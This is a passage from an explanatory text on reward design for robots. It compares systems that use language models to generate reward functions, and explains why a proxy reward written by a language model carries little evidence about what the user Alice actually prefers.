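Sadikoglu and colleagues compared their system with earlier ones, using the same language model and the same one-sentence requests. When asked to canter, the robots moved their feet in the right pattern 0.8% of the time with Eureka, 19.1% with CARD, 67.8% with Text2Reward and 70.5% with ROOT. Because the request was the same each time, these differences reflect how each system searches for a reward and are not evidence about what the person wants.

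This undermines the assumption behind inverse reward design, that Alice chose the proxy for the behaviour it leads to. If a language model writes the proxy after reading her request, the likelihood becomes

P(proxy | w) = sum over requests of P(request | w) × P(proxy | request)

Once the robot has seen Alice's request, the proxy adds no information about her weights, because the last factor doesn't contain them. Suppose she asks for a robot that reaches the target and avoids grass where possible, and the language model would respond with the detour proxy nine times out of ten however much she minds grass. If the robot knows that the language model wrote the proxy, it should update only on her request. If it believes Alice wrote the proxy herself, it will raise the probability of the high grass penalty from 0.50 to 0.79, as in the earlier example.

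If Alice watches the robot take each route and chooses to keep the detour, with the same reliability as before, the probability does rise to 0.79. Approving a reward she has not tested would be much weaker evidence, and accepting the only reward on offer would be no evidence.

A lava penalty in the generated code reflects what people generally think of lava, so the robot can reasonably use it as part of its prior. But it should not treat the penalty as evidence that Alice had considered lava and made up her mind about it.

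Some terms in a generated reward may not describe anything that anyone wants. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats generated rewards as hypotheses and tests them during training. It copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compares the copies on a common measure of success. The comparisons were unreliable while the agent was still weak, and the best reward could change as the agent improved. In a robot-arm task with hand-structured rewards, training on the task-faithful reward throughout gave an average peak success rate of 0.215, while starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching gave 0.389.

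The partial-progress reward helps a beginner, much as the thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' simulated agent eat. A robot would be mistaken to read it as one of Alice's wishes. Wu and colleagues' tests don't correct this kind of mistake, because their common measure of success assumes that somebody already knows what counts as doing the task. A robot would learn more about Alice in particular from a record of what she asked for, which behaviour she watched and what she changed than from the final code.
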